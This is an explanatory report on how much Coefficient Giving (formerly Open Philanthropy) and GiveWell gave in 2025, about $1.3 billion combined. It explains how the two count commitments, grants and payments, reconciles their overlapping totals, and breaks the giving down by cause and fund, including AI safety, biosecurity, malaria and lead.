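# How much Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and GiveWell give, and to which causes

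## Who the two funders are and how their giving is counted

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and GiveWell are American organisations that decide where other people's charitable money should go. Both have close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and arithmetic where possible, how money or effort can help others most. No other funders connected with the movement give as much. GiveWell relies on tens of thousands of donors, while Coefficient Giving relies mainly on one married couple. The two organisations share a history, some board members and a fair amount of money, so adding up their giving takes care. Together they gave about $1.3 billion in 2025.

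Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, after leaving their jobs and, according to GiveWell, raising $300,000 from former coworkers. Its researchers study programmes against disease and poverty in poorer countries, estimate what each achieves per dollar, publish their reasoning and recommend the most cost-effective. A programme scores "7x" if GiveWell thinks a dollar spent on it does about seven times as much good as a dollar given to a poor household with no strings attached. GiveWell's funding bar is the lowest score at which it will make a grant, and it moves as GiveWell's income and options change.

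GiveWell calls the four programmes it recommends most confidently its Top Charities. They provide bed nets against malaria, preventive malaria medicine during the season of highest risk, vitamin A supplements, and small payments to parents who bring their infants for vaccination. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, more than 35,000 donors gave that year, and donors let GiveWell's staff choose the recipients for nearly all of the money.

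### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving began inside GiveWell. In 2011 Cari Tuna, a former journalist, and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and looking for advice. GiveWell's list of proven charities was only partly useful to them, because donors with billions can also pay for laboratory research, lobbying, or organisations that do not exist yet. So Good Ventures and GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could consider any cause in any country.

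According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project moved into scientific research and global catastrophic risks from 2013 and became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. It left GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" in late 2019. It had directed nearly $1 billion in grants by then, and over $4 billion by mid-2025.

The separation took effect on 1 June 2017, and Karnofsky (2017) gave the reasons in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*. Most staff already worked on only one of the two projects. Some people assumed that Open Philanthropy wanted GiveWell's kind of evidence from the groups it funded, which it often did not. Karnofsky also worried that Open Philanthropy's more debatable grants could damage GiveWell's reputation for being thorough and fairly uncontroversial.

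The new organisation was a limited liability company. This meant giving up tax deductions on its running costs, but it let the organisation recommend things a charity could not easily support, such as investments in companies or, in principle, political donations. The company would employ the staff, and the grants would usually be paid by Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends gifts. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. People speak of money that Coefficient Giving "directs" because most of it belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation until a grantee receives it.

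The two organisations have stayed close. In a statement last updated in December 2025, GiveWell (2017) describes them as separate, with their own finances, staff and governing bodies. But Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, now GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Support from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures may cover at most 20 percent of GiveWell's operating expenses. That limit has little effect at present, since Coefficient Giving supplied about $40,000 of the $23 million that GiveWell spent on operations in 2025.

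Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it had worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025), and many outsiders thought the two were the same. That was becoming less accurate as it directed more money from other donors. The essay announcing the new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025) put this money at over $100 million in 2024, and at more than double that in 2025 up to the announcement. Coefficient Giving now offers these donors several kinds of help, including a list of possible grants tailored to their priorities and advice on the legal vehicle for their giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the advice is free to anyone looking to donate significant sums.

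When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, its programmes changed from internal divisions into funds that outside donors can pay into. Each fund now shows its own selection of featured grants, whereas Open Philanthropy kept one central database. This probably suits donors who care about a single cause, but it makes it harder for outsiders to calculate the organisation's yearly total by adding up individual grants.

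Coefficient Giving differs from GiveWell most in choosing causes before it looks at any charity. It judges each cause by how many individuals the problem affects and how badly, how little others spend on it, and how much a philanthropist could change. Its favourite example is lead poisoning, which it says causes around a million deaths a year, about as many as malaria or tuberculosis. Philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it before Open Philanthropy and its partners set up a fund for it in 2024.

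The causes that pass this test fall into two halves. Global health and wellbeing covers people and animals alive now or soon, and includes GiveWell's recommendations, lead and air pollution, medical research, economic growth, housing policy and farm animal welfare. Global catastrophic risks covers worldwide disasters, chiefly from advanced AI and engineered pathogens. Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios* explains how staff judge grants differently in each half. For global health and wellbeing, they ask roughly how much health or wellbeing a grant adds, and they expect recognisable results within about ten years. For catastrophic risks, they ask how far a grant lowers the chance of an event that would endanger billions of people, and they may never find out, because success means the event doesn't happen. The two halves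 contain more than a dozen funds, which vary widely in scope. The Lead Exposure Action Fund pools over $125 million from twelve partners to deal with one pollutant. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund covers all risk work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, and lists more than 250 grants worth over $400 million.

### Promised, raised, granted, paid

Between a donor's promise and a clinic's purchase, the same dollar passes several points at which somebody may write it down.

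The earliest figure is often a commitment, a promise to make a stated sum available over a stated period before anyone has chosen which charities will receive it. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy announced plans to give $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations from 2023 through 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) mentions a later commitment of $1 billion.

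Funds raised are the donations and formal pledges a funder receives in a year, whether or not it has passed any of the money on. The recipient can therefore count a pledge differently from the giver. Open Philanthropy announced the $300 million all at once, and GiveWell recorded it as $100 million raised in each of three years.

A grant is a decision to give an organisation a specific sum for a specific purpose. A disbursement is the payment itself, which can come years later. GiveWell's total for a year, called funds directed, is the full value of the grants it approved plus the donations people made to its Top Charities on its recommendation. Approved grants include those that GiveWell recommended and another funder paid for.

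GiveWell's metrics year runs from 1 February to 31 January, so its 2025 figures cover the year ending 31 January 2026. It uses these dates because donors give heavily in late December and early January, and a calendar year would split that giving season in two. For years before 2020, GiveWell reported another total, "money moved", which combined money coming in with money going out. It has since dropped that measure, and the old figures are not directly comparable with the new ones.

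A grant for clean water shows how much these counts can differ. Evidence Action, a charity that runs low-cost health programmes in Africa and Asia, puts tanks of liquid chlorine beside communal water points in rural Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. Villagers turn a valve to release a measured dose into a bucket, then fill it with water. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program*, the charity proposed a budget of $77.4 million, and GiveWell expected $12.7 million to come from other sources. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million to cover the rest, with Open Philanthropy as the funder.

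Only $48.8 million of this was unconditional. The remaining $15.9 million, about a quarter of the total, was an exit grant to wind the programme down without abruptly abandoning the villages it serves. Evidence Action receives this money only if GiveWell ends its support and the charity then decides to close the programme. Otherwise, the funder keeps it.

GiveWell currently counts a multi-year grant in full, including any conditional parts, in the year it commits the money. Under this rule, the whole $64.7 million counts toward metrics year 2021, although GiveWell recommended the grant in calendar year 2022. Open Philanthropy listed the same grant at $48,823,039, leaving out the exit money because it might never have to release that money.

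The spending was slower. Programme costs for 2022 and 2023 came to about $28.5 million in total, according to GiveWell's *Lookback*, its September 2025 review of how the grant had turned out. Funding for Kenya ran out at the end of 2024. Funding for Malawi and Uganda lasts between five and a half and seven years, so it could run until about the start of 2029. One grant can therefore correctly appear as $64.7 million in 2021, as $48.8 million in the funder's list, or as a series of smaller sums spread across most of a decade.

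The entry also stays the same when GiveWell later reassesses a grant. In the same review, GiveWell concluded that it probably would not make the grant again at its full size. Its cost-effectiveness estimate had fallen from about 7x to 5x, mostly because fewer people seem to use the dispensers than it had believed, while its funding bar had risen to about 10x. Funds directed reflect what GiveWell decided in a given year, based on what it knew then, and are a poor guide to how much money reached the field that year.

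### Adding the two totals

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation had directed over $1 billion in 2025. GiveWell raised $616 million in its 2025 metrics year and directed $427 million. Adding the two directed sums gives $1.43 billion, but this counts some of the money twice.

The overlap comes from the way the two work together. GiveWell finds a grant and recommends it. Coefficient Giving can refuse, but if it agrees it generally pays the grantee directly, and the money never passes through GiveWell's bank account. GiveWell still includes the grant in its funds directed, since its researchers picked it. Coefficient Giving has reason to include it too, since its donors paid. GiveWell puts the Coefficient Giving money that its grantmaking used in the 2025 metrics year at $128 million. Taking that off once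 gives:

$1,000 million + $427 million − $128 million = $1,299 million

or about $1.3 billion.

This calculation assumes that Coefficient Giving counted the same dollars in its own 2025 figure. Its earlier practice suggests that it did, since Open Philanthropy listed the chlorine grant as its own and noted that it had acted on GiveWell's recommendation. If it instead counted the entire $300 million in 2023, when it made the promise, that promise would create no overlap in 2025, and the combined figure would be closer to $1.4 billion. This seems less likely, but the headline figure alone is not enough to rule it out.

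GiveWell's accounts also list $100 million from Coefficient Giving as funds raised in 2025, the last third of the 2023 promise. This differs from the $128 million because GiveWell can book a pledge in one year and use it in another, and some of what it used in 2025 came from earlier commitments. The $128 million is the right amount to subtract when calculating total money directed, although subtracting $100 million would give $1.33 billion, which is the same after rounding. The choice would matter for a total based on the $616 million that GiveWell raised, but that total would measure something else, since much of that money is for grants in later years.

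Berger's figure is for 2025, while GiveWell's includes January 2026, and this one-month mismatch makes a large difference. GiveWell lists about $112 million in grants approved that January, more than a quarter of the year's funds directed. One of them, for $62.6 million, went to Malaria Consortium for bed nets in four Nigerian states. A calendar-year count would exclude these grants and include those from January 2025. The $128 million might also change if Coefficient Giving paid for any of the January 2026 grants and recorded them in its own 2026 accounts.

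Some smaller overlaps are harder to trace. GiveWell granted Coefficient Giving $1.85 million in December 2025 for follow-up work on trials in education. GiveWell also notes that the two organisations support and advise a number of shared donors. A gift that involved both could appear in both totals without being part of the $128 million. The $427 million also includes conditional grants, some of which GiveWell may never pay in full.

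The phrase "over $1 billion" gives only a minimum. The combined total would be $1.34 billion if the exact figure was $1.04 billion, and $1.4 billion if it was $1.1 billion. Rounding, unlike the difference in reporting years, can only have made the estimate too low.

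## Coefficient Giving in 2025: over $1 billion across its funds

Coefficient Giving directed more money in 2025 than in any earlier year. It reports a total of over $1 billion, more than 50 percent higher than in 2024. This is consistent with the 2024 figure of over $650 million in Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the 2025 total, more than double their 2024 contribution.

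Most of the giving is recent. Coefficient Giving directed more money in 2025 than in all the years up to late 2019 combined.

| Historical period | Money directed |
|---|---|
| First grants to late 2019 | Nearly $1 billion |
| Late 2019 to mid-2025 | About $3 billion, or roughly $550 million a year |
| 2024 alone | Over $650 million |
| 2025 alone | Over $1 billion |

The $3 billion is the difference between the running totals for late 2019 and mid-2025, so it includes 2024 and the first half of 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that by May 2026 the organisation's website listed a total of over $5 billion since 2014. The true figure must now be well above that, because the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety and related work in August 2026 alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

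### Where the billion went

Wikipedia lists thirteen funds, nine in global health and wellbeing and four in global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's letter and later posts about 2025 give totals for groups of these funds, but no breakdown by fund.

The clearest figures are for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations to work on the problem), up from $168 million in 2024. Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that the other half of the organisation approved over $400 million in grants for people and farm animals in 2025.

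The table keeps to these categories and treats each "over" as if it were the exact amount. Percentages are rounded.

| Category | 2024 | Share of 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | 26% | $351m | 35% |
| Biosecurity | $30m | 5% | $65m | 7% |
| Everything else | $452m | 70% | $584m | 58% |
| – Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | No separate figure | – | $400m | 40% |
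| – No published category | No separate figure | – | $184m | 18% |
| Total | $650m | | $1,000m | |

Giving to AI and biosecurity each more than doubled in a year, while giving to everything else grew by about 29 percent. AI accounts for roughly half of the $350 million increase. Much of the AI increase went to technical research on making AI systems safe, where giving rose from $46 million to $157 million.

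Giving outside AI still grew by about $130 million, so the expansion in AI did not require an overall cut to the rest of the budget. Individual programmes may have shrunk, but the published totals are too broad to show whether they did. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) reports that the largest single grant of 2024 paid for access to clean drinking water. One grant of that kind can noticeably change a fund's share of $650 million in annual giving, even when priorities stay the same.

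Much of the $184 million with no published category probably went to catastrophic risks. If the $400 million covers all of global health and wellbeing, then the other half of the organisation, which funds work on catastrophic risks, received nearly $600 million, or almost 60 percent of the 2025 budget. The AI figure may leave out grants for AI policy, since Coefficient Giving describes it as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. There is also no 2025 figure for the forecasting fund, which pays for research on predicting important events.

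But the $400 million may leave out money that followed GiveWell's recommendations. To illustrate the figure, Coefficient Giving names grantees from seven of its nine global health and wellbeing funds and briefly describes an eighth, the Global Growth Fund. It does not mention the ninth, Global Health & Wellbeing Opportunities, which pays for the malaria, vaccination and water programmes that GiveWell typically recommends. If that money is missing, adding the $128 million that GiveWell used in its 2025 metrics year would bring global health and wellbeing to about $528 million and the share for catastrophic risks to about 47 percent.

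The first reading seems more natural, because Coefficient Giving describes the figure as the year's grants for people and farm animals, without exceptions. But "over $400 million" could easily mean $450 million, and that difference alone would move five percent of the budget from one half to the other.

### What the grants databases leave out

The public records are less complete than they look, so adding up individual grants doesn't settle how much went to each cause. Open Philanthropy's old database listed an amount, a date and one focus area for each grant. The focus area followed the programme that made the grant, and grant titles can be misleading. For example, $563,248 for an AI tool that diagnoses rheumatic heart disease is listed as global health research, and about $1.6 million in general support for the London Initiative for Safe AI is listed as "capacity building" for catastrophic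 risks. Searching the titles for "AI" would count both grants, while adding up only the AI focus area would miss both.

The funds' separate databases now contain "the vast majority" of grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff usually add a grant within a few months, though they sometimes wait for the grantee to announce it first. They may combine similar grants in one entry. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publicity could endanger someone or make the work much less effective, especially in a sensitive political or legal setting. The databases also include some contracts for grant-like work, such as research that anyone can use.

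The delays matter most for the latest year. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco (2025) estimated how much several funders connected with effective altruism had given to each cause since the movement's early years. Jacco made several judgement calls, including removing Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in GiveWell's database, adjusting for inflation, and scaling up the unfinished 2025 figures. For example, GiveWell's list looked complete to the end of June, so Jacco doubled the total for the first half of the year.

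The first results suggested that giving across the movement had been falling steadily since 2022. A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Jacco replaced the 2024 and 2025 figures with estimates that allowed for late and unpublished grants, added some other funders, and withdrew the conclusion about a decline. Jacco acknowledged that the corrected figures were no longer comparable with those for earlier years, which had no similar correction.

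A gap of that size could change which of Coefficient Giving's two halves appears larger. Suppose it gave $600 million to catastrophic risks and $400 million to global health and wellbeing, but the public list left out half of the first sum. The list would show $300 million against $400 million, and the share for catastrophic risks would appear to be 43 percent instead of 60 percent. If half of both sums were missing, the shares would be correct and only the total would be wrong. Grants on AI policy or biosecurity seem more likely to need discretion than grants for bed nets, so the omissions may be uneven.

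The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an outside digest of funders in the field, later counted about $400 million in 226 public grants for 2025 from two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. This is more than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, probably because the two funds also pay for other things. Wikipedia lists Kurzgesagt, which makes popular science videos, among the grantees of Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities.

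Adding the $65 million for biosecurity to the Bulletin's count gives a minimum of about $465 million for catastrophic risks, or 46 to 47 percent of the year's giving, excluding any unpublished grants or money for forecasting. Catastrophic risks therefore probably received between 46 and 60 percent of the 2025 budget. This range is based on rounded totals, and some grants could reasonably go in either half, so a precise percentage for 2025 may be unreliable.

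The grant counts are harder to reconcile. Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical AI safety alone, but the Bulletin found only 226 across two funds with a much wider scope. Some small grants presumably share an entry, and others may still be missing.

Tools that collect the records automatically have also had trouble. When the *EA Grants Database*, a website that combines several funders' lists, first appeared, a reader noticed that it showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the Farm Animal Welfare Fund's own page listed newer ones. The site's author soon fixed the problem, but anyone who used the data before then would have seen giving appear to stop in the autumn.

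### The funds beyond the headline causes

Several funds work on problems other than bed nets, farm animals and catastrophic risks, which get most of the attention. Coefficient Giving publishes sums for some of these funds, but mostly as totals over several years, so estimates of their shares of the 2025 budget are rough.

The Abundance and Growth Fund, which started in 2025, plans to spend $120 million over three years. According to Wikipedia, the money comes from Good Ventures, Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison, and other donors. If spent evenly, that would be $40 million a year, or about 4 percent of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

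The Abundance and Growth fund concentrates on rich countries, above all the United States, where its staff think complicated rules and slow institutions raise costs and hold back innovation. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* lists housing, science policy, clean energy and clinical trial reform among the fund's subjects. The fund also pays for "living literature reviews", online summaries of academic research that their writers keep up to date.

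Housing is the area where the organisation has worked longest. It supports the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for laws that let people build more homes. In the decade before it announced the fund, Open Philanthropy gave almost $27 million to housing reform, less than the fund would spend in a year if it spread its spending evenly. Berger made some of the first grants himself, and these small sums were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder.

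In 2025 California passed a law allowing apartment buildings of up to nine storeys near frequent public transport. California YIMBY, one of the fund's grantees, was among many groups behind the bill. It co-sponsored the bill and helped assemble its supporters. Coefficient Giving thinks the law could lead to hundreds of thousands of new homes, though that depends on how much developers build.

The Science and Global Health R&D fund has received far more money. Coefficient Giving's *Science and Global Health R&D* reports more than 380 grants worth over $550 million since 2016. That averages a little over $50 million a year and is roughly a tenth of everything the organisation has directed. The fund has also put over $100 million into more than 30 "social investments" in companies whose products could help people. These investments may eventually return some of the money.

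The fund began with basic research and expanded its work on diseases of poor countries in 2023. Tuberculosis, malaria and rheumatic heart disease receive little research money relative to the harm they cause, partly because the people who need new treatments cannot pay much for them. Some grants go to laboratories and clinical trials, and others fund the last steps before a patient receives a treatment, such as negotiating its price. The Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works with governments and drug makers, used a grant to negotiate cheaper treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. A six-month course now costs the main international buyer $310, down from $400.

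The organisation also helped pay for late-stage trials of R21, a malaria vaccine that countries are now giving to children. Berger thinks Katharine Collins, who co-invented the vaccine as a graduate student and now works at Coefficient Giving, deserves much more of the credit than the later funders do.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately give any shares it obtains through charitable investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. Coefficient Giving will keep no financial interest. Money recorded as spending on catastrophic risks could therefore fund bed nets years later.

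The Lead Exposure Action Fund has a pool of over $125 million, and its partners include the Gates Foundation. Coefficient Giving's review of 2025 gives a figure of 3.5 million deaths a year from lead, an estimate by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre that estimates deaths from each cause worldwide. Elsewhere, Coefficient Giving has cited about one million.

One of the fund's grantees, Project Unleaded at Stanford University, is building on earlier work in Bangladesh. Researchers there identified spices as an important source of lead, which prompted the government to ban adulterated turmeric. Lead levels in the blood samples they tested fell by about 30 percent. The fund is paying to extend this approach to several other countries, where batteries or other sources may matter more than spices. The results in Bangladesh make the project promising, but there are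 no results from the new grants yet.

The Global Growth Fund began in mid-2025 and aims to speed up economic growth in poorer countries. It pays for research, advice to governments, and businesses that meet important local needs. Its head is Justin Sandefur, who was previously at the Center for Global Development, a think tank on international poverty. Coefficient Giving did not state a total for the fund in its reviews of 2025. The fund probably took a small part of that year's budget, since it had only started making grants that year and staff expected the pace to increase in 2026.

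The Effective Giving & Careers Fund also has no published total for the year. It supports groups that persuade people to give more, choose better charities or find more useful jobs. One grantee, Giving What We Can, asks people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income to charity, and it passed 10,000 pledgers in 2025. Another, the Dutch organisation Doneer Effectief, raised over $9 million that year for charities it considers effective. Such groups often pass donations on through GiveWell, so a small grant from this fund can show up again as a larger sum in another organisation's accounts, and counting both would exaggerate the movement's total.

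Two more funds mostly try to influence what governments do. The Air Quality Fund pays for pollution monitors and research in poorer countries. Nearly 40 percent of countries lack comprehensive public data on air quality. Ghana passed an air quality law in 2025 after one of the fund's grantees helped pay for monitors in Tema, a large industrial city. Coefficient Giving thinks similar grants contributed to laws or plans in the Gambia and Nigeria.

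The Global Aid Policy Fund supports campaigns for larger and better aid budgets. A grantee helped 95 organisations ask the European Commission to raise part of its 2028–2034 budget from €110 billion to €200 billion. The Commission put the larger sum in its draft, though governments may still reduce it. A modest grant would be extremely cost-effective if it caused even a small part of that increase, but nobody can say what the Commission would have proposed otherwise. This problem recurs in evaluating advocacy spending.

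In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched another fund, the $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund, to help governments take over essential health services that foreign donors are abandoning. It is larger than the three-year budget for abundance and growth.

### How much depends on Good Ventures

Subtracting other donors' money from each year's total gives a rough measure of how much Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation supplies.

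| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total directed | Over $650m | Over $1,000m |
| From other donors | Over $100m | Over $200m |
| Remainder, from Good Ventures | About $550m | About $800m |
| Good Ventures' share | About 85% | About 80% |

Other donors doubled their giving from $100 million to $200 million, but Good Ventures also gave roughly $250 million more than the year before, so its share of the total fell by only about five percentage points. The $200 million from other donors was less than the total for AI grants.

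Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (December 2025) reported that Good Ventures had roughly 50 percent more available assets than at the end of 2023. The announcement gave no dollar figure, so it can't be used to calculate what fraction of the couple's wealth they give away each year. It also said that Good Ventures generally wanted to give faster, so the higher spending was partly a choice, made easier by the growth in assets.

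Changes in the couple's wealth affect what the organisation will fund. By 2023 Good Ventures' assets had fallen, which was partly why Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar for global health and wellbeing to about 2,100x. On Open Philanthropy's scale, 2,000x is roughly equivalent to 9x on GiveWell's.

After assets recovered, Coefficient Giving lowered the bar only to about 2,000x. More money would normally lower it further, because the best opportunities get funded first, but Coefficient Giving had also found better places to spend, including the funds for lead, abundance and global growth. These newer funds have kept standards higher in the older funds, even though they take money that might otherwise have gone to them.

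The multi-donor funds now let donors support work on one problem without setting up an office or hiring experts, though Coefficient Giving's staff still select the grants. Good Ventures is itself a partner in both the lead fund and the abundance fund, so their totals include more than outside money. If Good Ventures supplied half of a $100 million fund, only the other $50 million would reduce Coefficient Giving's dependence on Good Ventures.

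Coefficient Giving expanded its partnerships team from two people to ten in 2025 to find more partners. In September 2026 it hired Joe Huston to lead that team, oversee the multi-donor funds and expand its advice to major philanthropists. Its Launchpad Funds programme offers people who want to start their own funds $200,000 to $10 million to develop an idea, or $10 million to more than $50 million to begin operating at scale. Each fund should eventually be able to use at least $100 million from other donors.

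If these new funds succeed, less of the field's money will pass through Coefficient Giving, which the organisation considers desirable. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) argues that a field with many independent funders can better survive one of them changing course, and has more room for disagreement about what works.

For now, Good Ventures' giving is growing in absolute terms. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected its $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations to make up a little over 10 percent of its 2026 giving, which implied a total of perhaps $1.6 billion. By September 2026, it was on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, and it had promised far more than $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations.

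Coefficient Giving describes the increase for global health and wellbeing as a one-off surge from Good Ventures. It expects other donors to have much more money available later, once they can sell assets whose value is now uncertain. Spending more today would smooth total funding over time and let charities hire and expand before the new money arrives.

The plan depends on how much those assets turn out to be worth, how much of the proceeds their owners give away soon, and how much of that goes to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thinks the eventual sum is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero.

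## GiveWell in 2025: $616 million raised and $427 million directed

Donors other than Coefficient Giving gave $516 million to GiveWell, or to charities on its recommendation, in the 2025 metrics year, up from $307 million the year before. Coefficient Giving's $100 million brought funds raised to $616 million, 49 percent more than in 2024. Funds directed grew only 8 percent, from $397 million to $427 million.

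Fundraising probably grew by slightly more than 49 percent. Some donors give directly to a charity because GiveWell recommends it, and GiveWell put less effort into tracking these gifts in 2025 because it considers the totals unreliable. GiveWell estimates growth would have been about 54 percent if it had counted 2024 the same way.

| Metrics year | Funds raised | From Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | From everyone else | Funds directed |
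|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $595m | $300m | $295m | $529m |
| 2022 | $603m | $350m | $253m | $439m |
| 2023 | $355m | $100m | $255m | $197m |
| 2024 | $415m | $108m | $307m | $397m |
| 2025 | $616m | $100m | $516m | $427m |

GiveWell raised nearly as much in 2021 and 2022, but Open Philanthropy supplied at least half of the money each year. When Open Philanthropy gave less in 2023, GiveWell's fundraising fell by 41 percent, although its other donors gave about as much as before.

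GiveWell raised a record amount in 2025, but it directed more money in 2021. It used to include its own operating costs in funds directed, and removing them lowered the 2023 total from $216 million to $197 million. The same adjustment would give about $518 million for 2021 and $425 million for 2022. With operating costs excluded, GiveWell directed about as much in 2025 as in 2022, and about $90 million less than in 2021.

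### Who gives

In 2025, 39 donors gave $1 million or more each through GiveWell. Together they gave about $360 million, or 73 percent of the $496 million that passed through its bank accounts. More than 23,000 people, two-thirds of the donors GiveWell could identify, gave less than $1,000 each and supplied about 1 percent of the money.

The year before, 26 donors had given at least $1 million each, for a total of $151 million. Donors at this level therefore account for $208 million of the $240 million increase in donations through GiveWell. The average per donor rose from about $5.8 million to $9.2 million, though a few very large gifts could have produced much of that rise. If Coefficient Giving's $100 million is included, about 40 sources supplied three-quarters of the money GiveWell raised in 2025.

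Donors of every other size also gave more, and the number of identified donors rose by 14 percent to 35,098, though this was still below the 41,862 who gave in 2021. Most of the increase in money came from people who had given before, whose donations rose from $251 million to $444 million. GiveWell depends less on Coefficient Giving than it did in 2022, but it now depends heavily on a small number of other rich people and could face a large funding gap if a few of them decided to give less.

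Donors let GiveWell choose the recipients for 95 percent of the money, up from 87 percent in 2024. Some of this increase comes from the new counting method, since the gifts GiveWell stopped tracking were mostly for particular charities. Without those gifts, the 2024 figure would have been about 90 percent.

Donations to the All Grants Fund rose the most in dollars, from $59 million to $154 million. This fund can pay for anything that meets GiveWell's standards, including risky new programmes. Donations to the Top Charities Fund rose from $64 million to $126 million, and unrestricted donations from $111 million to $199 million.

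GiveWell can use unrestricted donations for its own operating expenses, which came to $23 million in 2025: $17.3 million for staff and contractors, $4.2 million for administration and $1.6 million for outreach. That is a little over five cents for every dollar it directed. No donor, including Coefficient Giving, may cover more than 20 percent of these expenses. GiveWell gives away unrestricted money that it doesn't think it could use productively itself.

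### Raising next year's money

Most of the money GiveWell raised in 2025 was for grants in 2026 or later. GiveWell once tried to allocate all the money it raised in the same year. This worked in 2021 and 2022 because Open Philanthropy had committed enough to pay for any grant GiveWell recommended. GiveWell treated the $300 million that Open Philanthropy promised in 2023 as an "exit grant" and planned as though no more would follow.

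GiveWell now aims to start each year with enough money for all of that year's grants, according to its November 2024 post *An Update to GiveWell's Grant Deployment Timelines*. Investigating a grant often takes months, and GiveWell does not want to raise its funding bar partway through because donations are lower than expected. The exception is the Top Charities Fund, whose donations GiveWell commits within six months.

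GiveWell began 2025 with $413 million available, nearly enough for all the grants it approved that year. This sum included investment income and pledges that donors had not yet paid, so it probably already contained the last $100 million of Open Philanthropy's promise. If so, only the $516 million from other donors was new, and the amount left at the end of the year was roughly:

$413 million + $516 million − $427 million − $23 million = $479 million

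In February 2026, GiveWell was planning to grant a similar amount that year, $500 million or more. It has since more than doubled its plans and now expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, according to *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*.

Under the new approach, people who could have benefited from the money immediately have to wait or miss out. GiveWell considered lowering its bar instead and making more grants straight away. In its illustration, $200 million spent on programmes at 5x, which it very roughly equates to $15,000 per life saved, would prevent about 13,000 deaths, compared with about 26,000 at 10x.

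Waiting is better in this example only if 10x programmes are still available when GiveWell spends the money. GiveWell expected them to be, but promised to reconsider if donations grew much faster than predicted. They did, and the bar is now 6x. A dollar saved in 2024 by turning down a 9x programme may therefore end up paying for a 6x one. GiveWell could hardly have foreseen the jump in donations, but in hindsight it probably held back too much. But the reserve meant that it had money ready when the United States cut foreign aid in early 2025.

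### Two totals for the same year

In February 2026, GiveWell reported 131 grants worth $418 million for its 2025 metrics year. Its metrics report, published later in 2026, gives 128 grants and $427 million in funds directed for the same period.

GiveWell says the number of grants differs because the February count included three contracts. It says the dollar total is higher because the February total left out charity-specific donations, which are gifts to a Top Charity the donor chose.

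The second explanation is incomplete. Subtracting the $27.7 million in charity-specific donations from $427.3 million leaves $399.5 million in grants, about $18 million less than GiveWell reported in February. The three contracts may account for some of this difference. But funding for programmes other than the Top Charities fell only from $309 million to $303 million between the two accounts, so about $12 million of the difference must come from grants to the Top Charities. GiveWell may have reduced or reclassified a grant after February.

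The growth rate also depends on which total is used. GiveWell's February post reported an increase of more than 20 percent, while the metrics report gives 8 percent. GiveWell made about $344 million in grants in 2024, excluding charity-specific donations. $418 million is 22 percent more than that, and the later figure of $399.5 million is 16 percent more. The 8 percent figure is lower because it includes charity-specific donations, which fell by $25 million, partly because GiveWell tracked fewer of them.

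### Less for malaria, more for everything else

Malaria remained GiveWell's largest cause in 2025, but its share of funds directed fell from 68 percent to 39 percent. The dollar amounts below are GiveWell's rounded percentages multiplied by each year's total.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria prevention and treatment | 68% ($270m) | 39% ($167m) |
| Vaccination | 3% ($12m) | 12% ($51m) |
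| Malnutrition treatment | 3% ($12m), including iron | 9% ($38m) |
| Water | 1% ($4m) | 8% ($34m) |
| Vitamin A | 14% ($56m) | 7% ($30m) |
| Iron supplements and fortified food | Included under malnutrition | 7% ($30m) |
| Livelihoods | 2% ($8m) | 3% ($13m) |
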